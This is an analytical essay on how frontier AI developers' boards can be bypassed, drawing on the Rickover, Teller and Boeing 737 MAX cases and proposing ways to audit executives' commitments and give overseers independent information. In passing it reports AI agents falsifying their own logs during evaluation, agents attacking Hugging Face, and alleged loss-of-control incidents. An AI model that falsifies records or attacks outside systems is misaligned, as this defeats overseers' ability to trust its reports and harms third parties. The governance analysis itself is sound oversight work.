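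An external auditor could be very useful to a board if the auditor reports to the directors and not only to the executives who signed the accord. But a company faces no penalty under the accord for breaking its promises, though it risks embarrassment and the president's anger. The accord can't give CAISI the power to compel a test, whatever role CAISI comes to play, and the accord doesn't release any company from its duties under state or federal law.

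Chief executives also can't keep every promise in the accord by themselves. Only a company's board can create a board committee, so an executive who promises the president one needs his directors to agree. He was speaking for them if they agreed before he signed, but if they first heard about the promise from the news, they could vote against it only after he had made it to the president on their behalf.

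## Earlier cases: Rickover, Teller and Boeing

Technical leaders dealt directly with presidents and legislators long before frontier AI. Three American cases are old enough for us to know how the technology turned out. The Navy's nuclear reactors worked very well, nobody managed to build the laser weapon, and two airliners of the same model crashed within five months. The reactors' success suggests that going around an overseer doesn't always do harm.

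### Rickover and the Navy's reactors

From 1949 Captain Hyman Rickover ran the naval reactors branch of the Navy's Bureau of Ships while also holding a post at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear technology (The Globalist). Schratz (1983), in *Admiral Rickover and the Cult of Personality*, calls this double responsibility "fortuitous" and thinks Rickover saw nuclear power as an opportunity for himself as well as for the Navy. The Navy's strongest hold over him was promotion, because it can promote only about 5% of its captains to admiral and the rest must eventually retire.

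Early on, Rickover bypassed some of his immediate superiors to get a supporting directive from Admiral Nimitz, the chief of naval operations, according to a submarine officer who helped him and who wrote the foreword to Duncan (1990), *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*. Rickover later relied on Congress, which the foreword calls the real source of his power. He was deferential to its members and abrasive with almost everyone else.

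In July 1952 a board of officers passed Rickover over for promotion for the second time, which normally ends a captain's career. The Navy secretary, the AEC's chairman and his superiors in the Bureau of Ships had all asked the board to promote him, according to Time's *The Man in Tempo 3*. The Senate Armed Services Committee then held up the promotions of 39 other captains until the Navy explained itself. Time reported that the next Navy secretary, Robert Anderson, announced a special board that would choose one rear admiral "qualified in the field of atomic propulsive machinery for ships", and Rickover got his promotion.

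This does not meet the definition of bypass, because the Constitution gives the Senate the power to confirm promotions, the officers on the board gave their judgment first, and the Navy's civilian head had wanted Rickover promoted all along. But the episode showed the Navy that Congress would protect him, and Carpenter's bureau chiefs gained their autonomy in the same way. Congress later initiated Rickover's promotion to four-star admiral. By then he had passed the legal age limit, retired and returned to active duty, so the normal selection procedures no longer covered him, according to a statement published by the Naval History and Heritage Command.

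The Navy also lost much of its control over who commanded its ships. Its personnel bureau nominated officers for nuclear training, but no officer could command a nuclear-powered ship unless Rickover had interviewed and accepted him. According to the foreword, he got rid of every likely successor as soon as one appeared. His opponents in the Navy waited for him to retire or die.

Rickover's safety record was excellent. When the commercial reactor at Three Mile Island had an accident in March 1979, he was responsible for 152 reactors, the oldest running since 1953. Duncan writes that none had suffered an accident even remotely as serious. The Nuclear Museum considers Rickover largely responsible for the absence of reactor accidents in the US Navy. Duncan wrote an official history and was close to his subject, but a serious reactor accident would have been hard to hide for 26 years. The nuclear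 submarine Thresher sank in 1963, however. The inquiry could not determine the immediate cause, but it showed that all the shipyards urgently needed to improve their work.

Rickover watched his subordinates far more closely than his superiors watched him. His representatives at shipyards sent him weekly letters with their assistants' reports attached. The head of a field office could comment on these reports or cross out paragraphs he thought minor, but he could not reword them, and the crossed-out text had to stay legible. Rickover also took scheduled phone calls from 16 people on Mondays and Fridays, 20 on Wednesdays, and 19 others on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Teams of about a dozen people, none of whom worked for the shipyard, audited it for a week at a time. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Rickover kept E, the probability that the superior is informed, close to 1.

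In 1982 the Navy secretary forced Rickover out at the age of 82. That year President Reagan signed an executive order that kept the double post but set an eight-year term for later directors, and Congress later wrote the arrangement into law. The government evidently thought Rickover's system was worth keeping, but that nobody should again run it for more than thirty years, as he had.

### Teller, Woodruff and the X-ray laser

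The University of California ran the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, under a contract with the Department of Energy. Roger Batzel directed the laboratory in the early 1980s. Roy Woodruff, one of his associate directors, was responsible for the X-ray laser, a proposed weapon that would use a nuclear explosion to power beams to destroy missiles in flight. The laser was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence plan.

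Edward Teller, a founder of the laboratory, did not manage the project, but he had far better access to Washington than the people who did. In a 1987 memo quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1988), Woodruff wrote that a discussion between Teller and Reagan had been "a major factor" in the decision to go ahead with the initiative.

In December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, and the chief arms negotiator, Paul Nitze, about a more powerful version that nobody had yet tried in a nuclear test. He told Nitze that one device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. In April 1985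 Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA.

Woodruff drafted letters of correction to Keyworth and Nitze. The letter to Keyworth said that the agreement was only "qualitative" and that the laser was not ready for engineering. The letter to Nitze said of the desk-sized weapon, "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel said he preferred that neither letter go out, and neither did. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, recorded his reasons in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988). Batzel thought Keyworth, a physicist who knew Teller as a "technical optimist", would not misread him. The letter to Nitze discussed how much money the laser needed, and Batzel thought such requests should go through the Department of Energy.

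Woodruff could still talk to officials in person. He met Keyworth briefly in February 1984 and spent about two hours with Nitze a year later. But he left Nitze nothing in writing, so Nitze had Teller's claims on paper and had to remember Woodruff's doubts. Woodruff told GAO that he had no opportunity to put his views to McFarlane or Casey.

In October 1985 Woodruff resigned as associate director. He later filed a grievance with the university, complaining that Teller and Wood had "undercut my management responsibility", according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). He said the laboratory had reduced him to entry-level status after he made his allegations, and the university eventually promised him a job of "suitable" status, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading 'Star Wars' Data*.

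GAO's findings complicate the usual account, in which an honest manager was silenced while a famous scientist misled the government. Livermore staff, including Woodruff himself, had made statements through the official channel that were similar to most of those he objected to. About two weeks after drafting his correction to Keyworth, Woodruff sent him and other officials a memo describing two of the three measurements as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". GAO also interviewed scientists who knew the project, and they did not generally agree on whether the disputed statements were accurate.

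GAO did not check whether the laser claims were true. It used the official channel's information as its standard without verifying it, and did not try to establish what anyone had said in meetings. If the official channel was also too optimistic, Teller would look reasonable by comparison. GAO also did not search Livermore's records for anything like the desk-sized weapon, the most extravagant claim. Batzel told Congress in 1986 that no data supported that claim. In 1989 GAO refused a demand led by Representative Pete Stark to retract the report, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

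Two physicists who investigated for the Department of Energy judged Teller less harshly, concluding that he and Wood had presented their views as their own, not the laboratory's. One of them, George Dacey, also concluded that Batzel had acted within his authority, though he thought the record would have been more complete with more of Woodruff's views in writing. The officials who received the claims did not feel misled, but that is weak evidence that they weren't, because people who believe an exaggeration often don't realize it.

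Teller's letters don't count as bypass either. They did not commit Livermore to anything, and Woodruff had drafted his first correction within six days. The laboratory knew about the letters in time to respond, but it decided not to do so in writing and gave up its best chance to correct the record. Nobody ever built the weapon. Woodruff's successor said in GAO's inquiry that it had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still wasn't.

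As a remedy, the laboratory planned a written policy to distinguish management's official views from scientists' personal ones. This would help an official in Nitze's position know whose opinion he was reading, but it wouldn't provide him with a second opinion.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an airliner is safe to fly, but it leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer. At Boeing, employees called "authorized representatives" check on the FAA's behalf that a design meets the agency's rules. An FAA office supervises them. Boeing's managers can take a dispute to senior FAA officials, who may overrule the agency's specialists.

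The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it openly criticizes Boeing and the FAA, which have both suggested that the certification complied with the rules. But it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

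In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, 43% thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 34% cited fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report problems. People with complaints may be more likely to answer such surveys, so the true proportions could be lower.

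The most serious information that failed to reach the FAA was about MCAS, software that relied on one sensor at a time and could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, although no rule required Boeing to disclose it. In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training.

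In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the plane's stabiliser further at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Some of their colleagues in Seattle knew, because it affected flight tests they had taken part in, but did not tell them. When an overseer has several offices, one office may therefore make a decision without relevant information that another office has.

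On other matters, the specialists knew the facts but managers overruled them. FAA rules require manufacturers to limit the damage that fragments of an exploding engine can do. Specialists thought the MAX's rudder cable was too exposed, and a panel of FAA experts and managers agreed in January 2017. Senior managers approved the design against the advice of at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts.

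Boeing also stopped putting copper foil, which protects fuel tanks from lightning, on part of the wings of its 787. It had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil when the FAA's oversight office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA management reversed the decision. One FAA official told the committee's staff that he thought building the wings before approval was a way to game the system, since scrapping them would cost Boeing millions. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, answered correctly that manufacturers build unapproved parts at their own risk and can't deliver them without approval, but each finished wing still made a refusal more expensive.

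The 787's batteries come closest to showing the harm that can follow when managers ignore a specialist. An FAA engineer had proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel container, but managers left the decision to Boeing's delegated organisation, which judged that the plane didn't need one. Two batteries failed in January 2013, with fire and smoke, and the FAA grounded the fleet. It then required a steel container, according to a former FAA engineer who testified to the committee.

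Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS. The disputes in which managers overruled specialists concerned rudder cables and lightning, which played no part in the crashes, so they are evidence of how the FAA worked but not of why the planes crashed. MCAS is the better example of bypass because it was within the FAA's remit, the officials who needed to know about the redesign did not hear of it in time, and the consequences were irreversible.

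Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the agency a say over which of a manufacturer's employees may act for the FAA, and forbids their supervisors to interfere with that work. It also requires FAA officials to disclose private contacts with a manufacturer while its appeal is pending. FAA managers can still overrule their specialists, and it would be hard to run the agency if they couldn't. A Delaware court later let shareholders sue Boeing's directors for failing to monitor safety.

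### Why the reactors turned out better

Rickover was personally accountable in a way the others were not. He knew that a serious reactor accident would end his career, and he stayed in his job long enough to face the consequences of his mistakes. Teller could describe a weapon without having to deliver it. Boeing gave Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, restricted stock options after the first flight to thank him for keeping to schedule, and Teal had moved to another programme before the first crash. Boeing itself suffered badly when the MAX was grounded for at least 18 months, but the risk of such harm evidently did not influence the people making the decisions enough.

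A second technical voice explains less of the difference, because all three cases had one. Woodruff met with Nitze for two hours, and the FAA's specialists put their objections in writing. Rickover's representatives reported to someone who would take the blame if he ignored them. An FAA manager who overruled a specialist was more likely to hear from an angry manufacturer the next day than to face an accident inquiry. Rickover also had few people above him who could challenge his engineering, and the foreword to Duncan describes him as increasingly unpredictable and heedless of his failing powers. He might have badly needed a second voice if he had stayed another ten years.

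The quality of feedback probably matters most. Naval reactors ran every day, and inspectors could find a bad weld before it hurt anyone. The X-ray laser depended on occasional underground tests that were hard to interpret. Wood briefed Casey on results that Livermore later found wrong and revised that summer. A press report also blamed flawed instruments for inaccurate data, and GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) found that the Department of Energy had reconfigured its test equipment. The MAX carried passengers for 17 months before MCAS caused a crash, and every safe flight seemed to confirm the design was sound.

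Rickover had good feedback partly because he arranged for weekly reports from the shipyards that nobody could edit. Boeing got a clear warning from its own simulator in 2012, which could have been as useful as anything Rickover received if it had reached the right people at the FAA.

The cases also differ in what the bypassed overseers knew. The officers who refused to promote Rickover had no special knowledge of reactors, and the AEC remained responsible for reactor safety whatever they decided. The FAA's specialists objected to the design itself. Bypassing a promotion board is much less likely to cause an accident than bypassing engineers who have found a fault.

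Frontier AI developers learn about common faults quickly because millions of people use their models and complain. On rare and severe failures, their position is closer to Boeing's in 2017, because many uneventful days provide little evidence about the worst one.

### How much three cases can prove

These cases are a poor sample because they are famous for how they ended. If freedom from oversight raised the chance of a disaster during a leader's career from 1% to 5%, about 95 out of 100 such leaders would still retire without one. Rickover's record would therefore be almost as likely if his autonomy was dangerous as if it was harmless. His 152 reactors are strong evidence of how well he built and ran reactors, but they count as roughly one case for judging the effect of autonomy, because the same man was in charge of them all.

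A disaster would be more informative because, with the same numbers, it would be five times as likely under a leader free of oversight as under one subject to it. But that holds only if someone chose the case before knowing how it ended. The MAX case doesn't meet that condition, since nobody would have written a congressional report on the plane's certification if it had flown safely.

These three cases also can't separate the effects of accountability, a second voice and feedback, because Rickover differed from the others in at least two of these, as well as in technology, customer and temperament. The ranking above is therefore a judgement about mechanisms, and another reader could reasonably put accountability first.

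A single case can still disprove a claim that something always happens. Rickover's case shows that a technical leader whom his own service can't remove can run a safe programme. The MAX case shows that an overseer can lack information that somebody in its organisation has. To estimate how often outside backing leads to harm, a researcher would have to list leaders who had such backing, including the many now forgotten, before looking at how their projects turned out.

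## How to tell bypass from ordinary delegation

To learn how common bypass is at one developer, an auditor should list every commitment the company's leaders made to outside parties over a year, for example, including those nobody complained about, and ask the same questions about each. An auditor who starts from the deals that caused a scandal will overestimate how common bypass is.

### Five questions about each commitment

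The auditor first has to establish that the decision belonged to the overseer, using documents written before the talks began. Suppose a board has already approved sales of existing models up to $50 million. A chief executive who signs a $30 million sale and reports it a month later is using authority the board gave him. A list of decisions reserved for the board, if drawn up after an argument such as the one over the ChatGPT launch, wouldn't settle whose decision it was at the time.

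For commitments within the overseer's remit, there are five things to find out:

1. When did talks begin?
2. When did the overseer hear?
3. When did the commitment become binding?
4. Who told the overseer?
5. What changed after a challenge?

Talks begin when someone first discusses terms, which may be months before a lawyer drafts anything. That date shows how long the executives had to tell the board. Giving the board one day's notice is more excusable after three days of talks than after six months.

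The second date is the day the overseer learned the relevant facts. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a director who keeps quiet about problems an audit found in an AI system while the board approves a wider roll-out. An auditor should record the day the board learned of the problems, even if the board had discussed the system many times before.

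The signature date is the easiest to find, but a deal may become binding earlier or later. A contract that allows exit without penalty doesn't bind until that clause expires, while a public announcement can make it very hard to withdraw from a deal that nobody has signed. The auditor should therefore record the signature date and also estimate when cancelling stopped being worthwhile.

It matters who told the overseer, because a board that hears about a deal only from the executive who negotiated it has no way to check his account. An objection in the minutes may have changed nothing, so checking its effect requires comparing the terms before and after it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) warns about records in which a real challenge appears only after the decision, so the date of an objection matters as much as its content.

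### A ledger of ten commitments

Imagine a developer whose board has reserved all ten of the decisions below. The numbers are days since talks began.

| Commitment | Board heard | Terms final | Signed | Who told the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for a bank | 15 | 45 | 50 | Chief executive |
| Research access for a university | 10 | 30 | 40 | Head of research |
| Software for an airline | 20 | 60 | 75 | Head of sales |
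| Chatbot for a tax office | 40 | 90 | 110 | Chief executive |
| Hospital contract | 43 | 40 | 45 | Chief executive |
| Chip purchase | 76 | 70 | 80 | Finance chief |
| Model for a foreign ministry | 26 | 25 | 28 | Chief executive |
| Exclusive sales deal | 58 | 35 | 38 | Chief executive |
| Army contract | 5 | 3 | 4 | Press |
| Unreleased model for a phone maker | 91 | 50 | 55 | Press |

Directors objected to four of these commitments, and none of the ten changed as a result.

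The board heard about four of the ten deals before the terms were final, so the rate of timely notice is 40%. This shows that the executives can inform the board in time when they choose to, but not that they told it the important facts or that the directors read the papers. The rate also counts every deal equally, whatever its size. If the four timely deals were worth $10 million each, the next three $100 million each and the last three $1 billion each, timely notice would cover only about 1% of the money.

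The hospital contract, the chip purchase and the foreign ministry's model are harder to judge. The board heard about each one two to four days before signing, so it could still legally refuse. If refusing the hospital would have required only an apology, the notice was late but good enough. If the foreign minister had already announced the deal, the board may have had no real choice. An auditor who can't find out whether the board had a real choice could report the rate of timely notice as a range from 40% to 70%.

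If signature counts as the moment of commitment, the rate of notice after commitment is 30%. This is strong evidence of a reporting failure, but it isn't the rate of bypass. Suppose the exclusive sales deal let either side leave free of charge within 30 days of signature. The board heard about it after 20 days, so it would still have had ten days to cancel and would not have been bypassed. By contrast, the army had dropped its other supplier on the day it signed, and the phone maker had spent five weeks building the model into its product. Both deals meet all three conditions of bypass. The hospital, chip and ministry deals might also meet them, so the ledger contains between two and five cases of bypass.

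The rate of changes after a challenge is 0%, whether the auditor divides by the ten commitments or by the four objections. Objecting had no visible effect that year. This is weak evidence that objecting never has an effect, because if one in five of a board's objections normally succeeded, four in a row would still fail about 41% of the time. The executives may also have had good answers to all four objections.

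### Checking the ledger

Everything in such a ledger could come from the people whose conduct it describes, so the simplest check is to compare the developer's records with the outside party's. Rosenbacke and colleagues list double-entry bookkeeping among their older examples of this idea, since an accountant who records every sum twice will notice many errors when the entries disagree. If the developer's calendar dates the first meeting with the phone maker to June, but the phone maker's emails mention terms in April, the executives had two more months to tell the board than the ledger suggests. Such disagreements are common even without bad faith. Press accounts of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement differ about which side started the talks.

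The comparison also helps to estimate how many commitments are missing. Suppose the developer's contract register lists eight commitments, and the auditor added the army and phone deals from news reports, bringing the ledger to ten. A sample of outside parties then opens its files, which show six commitments, four of them in the register. The register therefore seems to contain about two-thirds of all commitments, which puts the total at about twelve, so the ledger probably still lacks about two. If the board never heard of those two, timely notice falls from 40% to 33%.

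This method assumes that a deal missing from one side's records is no more likely than any other deal to be missing from the other side's. Secret deals break this assumption because both sides may have agreed to write nothing down, so the estimate of twelve is probably too low. Outside parties may also refuse to cooperate. A commercial partner might open its files if its contract requires it to, but an army often won't.

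The auditor has to look for channels that leave no official record, such as personal phones, disappearing messages and private dinners. Travel bookings, expense claims and visitor logs can show that a meeting took place even if nobody took notes. Access logs are better evidence, because a partner can't test an unreleased model without credentials, so the log may date the start of a deal more reliably than anyone's memory. The executives shouldn't control this log. After agents under evaluation at OpenAI falsified their own logs, Rosenbacke and colleagues made a similar rule for AI agents, that the monitoring system should record the agents' activity rather than leaving the agents to do it.

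Finally, the auditor should interview the negotiators, the company's lawyers and the directors separately, before they can compare recollections. Each should distinguish what they saw themselves from what they heard from someone else, because several claims may rest on one source. All the screenshots in Sutskever's memo about Altman, for example, came from one colleague. Agreement between witnesses can also mislead. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a Talmudic rule that freed the accused if every judge voted guilty, on the reasoning that a court in which no judge found anything in his favour had stopped looking for it. If eight employees give the same date in the same words, they may all have read the same briefing note.

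### When the ledger misleads

A board that never vetoes anything scores 0% in the ledger. It may be captured, meaning that it has come to serve the executives it is supposed to check, or it may influence proposals so early that it has nothing left to veto. The score is the same in both cases.

The auditor can often tell bypass from ordinary delegation by comparing drafts of a contract from before and after the board discussed it. Suppose the draft on day 15 let the airline keep a copy of the model on its own servers. The board discussed the deal on day 20, and by day 40 that clause was gone. The board had changed the deal, even though no director formally objected. The auditor should also ask the executives which deals they abandoned after talking to a director, because those won't appear in a list of commitments.

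A board that never changes the drafts it receives may still honestly agree with the executives. One way to find out is to ask each director, alone, what the main risk of a deal was and why it was worth taking. Directors who can explain this have probably made up their own minds. If most of them can't, the board wasn't checking the executives' decisions, whether because of capture or laziness.

Press reports can also make a company look worse than it is. A chief executive might plan to brief the board on Thursday about a deal due for signature the following week, but a newspaper publishes the story on Tuesday. A ledger would then show that the board learned of the deal from the press. The auditor can check when somebody wrote the board paper and put it on the agenda. If that was before the journalist called, the company's internal reporting was working.

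This excuse wouldn't work for the army contract or the phone maker's model. Both stories appeared after the deals were signed, so any briefing still to come would also have been late.

An error in the company's favour is probably more common. For example, a secretary might email directors a 200-page contract at eleven at night, and the chief executive might sign it the next afternoon. The ledger would still show notice before signature. A rule that notice counts only if it includes a short summary and arrives at least five working days before signature would prevent this, but it would slow signing somewhat.

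### What outsiders can measure

People outside a developer can usually find out when an agreement was announced and sometimes when it was signed, but rarely when the board learned of it. They can, however, read what the company says its board will do.

Stelling and colleagues' December 2025 evaluation is the most detailed attempt to score those promises. They read only the twelve developers' safety frameworks, not other documents such as research papers. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher gave the initial governance scores, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. The median developer scored 18% overall and 20% on governance.

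Two criteria concerned oversight from the top of the company. The first was whether the board has a committee that oversees decisions involving risk. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90%, Anthropic 25%, Microsoft and the startup Magic 10% each, and the other seven developers zero. The second was whether any body outside the board provides oversight. Anthropic scored 75% for its trust, Google DeepMind 10%, and the other ten zero. Anthropic averaged 50% across the two criteria, OpenAI and Naver averaged 45% each, and no other developer averaged more than 5%.

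These scores are weak evidence of practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it publishes. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. The scores also reflect whether a framework describes a process, not how good that process is, so a board committee whose members never read the board papers could earn the same score as a diligent one.

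A single document can also omit oversight that exists. OpenAI scored zero for oversight outside the board even though its nonprofit parent appoints the operating company's directors, presumably because its safety framework doesn't describe that power. The evaluation used a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI, which carried out the evaluation, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, although G42 scored zero on both of these criteria.

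The two criteria don't cover dates, which is the biggest problem for detecting bypass. The hypothetical developer in the ledger could copy OpenAI's wording about its board committee, score 90%, and still leave its directors to learn of an army contract from the newspaper. Safety frameworks mostly cover training and releasing models, so many of the deals in the ledger might never come up under them.

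A written policy is more useful as a standard for judging records. The version of Anthropic's framework in the evaluation said the trust would receive deployment decisions, and the safeguards report behind them, before deployment. An auditor who found a report dated after the deployment would have found a breach. The passage about OpenAI's committee that Stelling and colleagues quote lets it review decisions "as necessary" and sets no deadline. Google DeepMind's framework once named three councils with a role in governance, but a later version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", which makes it hard for an auditor to identify the responsible body and check when it was informed.

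### The four-part test in *Who Can Say No?*

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish evidence that somebody can actually stop them. Their paper, from October 2026, asks developers, investors, governments and businesses that use AI who inside the organisation can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. An answer to any of these questions must contain four things:

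- the name of a person with authority over the decision, rather than a committee or job title
- the date on which the arrangement came or will come into force
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions were stopped
- a stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened

They would publicly call anything less a non-answer. A company can meet the test without a new law or its competitors' agreement. They also don't treat a high number of stops as a good score, since frequent stops may mean either that the supervisor is alert or that the company's earlier checks are poor. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop them.

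This is a real improvement on scoring policies, because it involves looking for signs that a power works. But the evidence behind it is thin. The paper supports its proposals with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank capital rules, which the authors offer as illustrations, not proof. They accept that none of the theories they cite shows that their measures will work. Three of the four authors also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

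A successful test of a stop may not reveal much either. Halting a training run in a drill, with no customer waiting, shows that the procedure works, but not that the person in charge would halt a product on which a partner has spent $1 billion. The Swiss bank regulator, for example, used many of its powers over Credit Suisse but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

Naming one person is awkward when a whole board makes the decision, though a company could name each director and publish how they voted. Naming individuals may also make people choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues raise this problem, citing a surgeon who keeps his patients' death rate low by refusing the sickest. They would judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence at the time, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

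The count of changed decisions is easy to manipulate. A chief executive can raise it by adding a clause to every contract that the directors are sure to strike out. The authors expect companies to game these measures and want an independent supervisor to keep the raw logs. But they ask companies to start publishing the measures before the supervisor exists, when nobody outside the company could check the count.

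The imaginary developer would also pass the test. It could truthfully name its chief executive, give the date its approval rules took effect, report ten commitments, four challenges and no changes, and say that it had never used or tested a stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues could reply that the test only makes an answer checkable, and that readers would notice the lack of stops. Readers would still not learn that the board had found out about two of the deals from the press. The fuller decision record they propose would help, because somebody would have to write it before acting, but the public would see only a summary. If the company also published the date its board learned of each commitment and the date the contract became binding, anyone could see which commitments the board learned of only after they were binding.

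## Giving overseers information that executives do not control

To hear about deals sooner, a board needs an independent information channel, a source of facts that the executives it oversees can't edit or close. A ledger of dates can only show afterward that the board heard too late. Developers have at least four designs for this channel.

| Design | What the overseer receives | From whom | Who can stop it |
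|---|---|---|---|
| Board safety committee | Briefings and test results before a release | Executives and their staff | Executives, by leaving things out |
| Internal audit | Checks on whether staff follow the company's rules | Employees who report to the board | Whoever controls the auditors' jobs and budget |
| Embedded evaluators | Tests by people who don't work for the company | An outside organisation | The developer, by narrowing or ending access |
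| Protected staff access to directors | Warnings that nobody asked for | Any employee | Whoever can dismiss the employee |

### What reaches the Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. In the latest known change, Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. He also became a non-voting observer on the operating company's board, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). An observer can hear what the directors hear, though much of that presumably comes from executives.

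In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A director with these views is unlikely to accept a reassuring briefing without questions. His expertise also lets him judge safety evaluations that most directors would have to take on trust, but only the ones he sees.

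The committee's power over releases covers GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI began deploying Astra the week before Christiano joined, so he had no part in that decision. No known public record shows what the other members saw, what they asked for or whether they set conditions.

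Known public records also don't show when the SSC learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. When Christiano joined, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his views. The committee may well have heard within hours, which would have given it well over a month before Astra's release to ask whether the new model's agents might do the same. If it first learned the details from the outside investigators' report of 26 August, it had about a week.

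The simplest remedy would be to automatically send the committee any monitoring alert above a certain severity at the same time as executives receive it, so that nobody has to decide whether to tell the committee. The committee would need staff to handle the volume. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI had 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and a few part-time directors can't investigate that many themselves.

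### Internal auditors and risk officers

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work. They report to the board rather than to the managers they check. *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that internal auditors could find weak risk management, give directors a more accurate picture and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. It also warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value is limited by the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice.

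The accounting fraud at the telecommunications company WorldCom shows why it matters whom internal auditors can report to. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the company's head of internal audit, began to suspect that it was recording ordinary costs as investments. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone the work. She went to the chairman of the board's audit committee instead, and WorldCom soon disclosed $3.8 billion in improperly recorded expenses. If she could have taken her findings only to the chief financial officer, he might have kept them from the board for much longer.

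Much of the auditor's work at an AI developer would be answering questions with definite answers, such as whether the Deployment Safety Board approved three enhancements to GPT-4 or one, and whether a partner received credentials for an unreleased model before the directors heard of the deal. An auditor with access to the approval records and the access logs could answer either question in an afternoon. Helen Toner had no such auditor to ask, and she says she learned the answer to the first question only later.

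Internal auditors have a large advantage over outsiders because they already owe the company confidentiality. A developer can show them model designs and customer contracts that it would never show to an evaluator who might later work for a competitor. But internal auditors probably own stock options and socialize with the people they audit. The board should at least appoint the head of audit, set that person's pay and the audit budget, and require its own consent to a dismissal. A chief executive who controls these decisions can keep information from overseers without interfering with any report.

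Some evidence from banking suggests that reporting lines matter. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, studied US banks (372 in the full sample) during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer, the executive who monitors exposure to losses, reported directly to the board had smaller share price losses and higher returns on equity than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More conventional signs of good governance, including board independence, mostly had no effect or were associated with worse results.

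The study was observational. It controlled for the board's size and independence and the chief executive's shareholding, but a bank that lets its risk officer go straight to the board may also have been more cautious in ways that are hard to measure. A risk officer also helps make decisions that an internal auditor would only check afterwards. Share prices reflect shareholders' losses, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people.

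Still, the result about independent boards fits what OpenAI's former directors describe. A majority of independent directors is of limited use if everything they know comes from management. Frontier developers seem to have put more effort into independent boards than into this kind of reporting line, since their median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. An AI risk officer would have a harder job than a bank's risk officer, though, because banks have decades of data on bad loans and nobody has comparable data on models that deceive their developers.

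### The terms for embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Until recently, outsiders got much less access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, and that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Developers also controlled much of what the public learned from outside assessments. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside assessors' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

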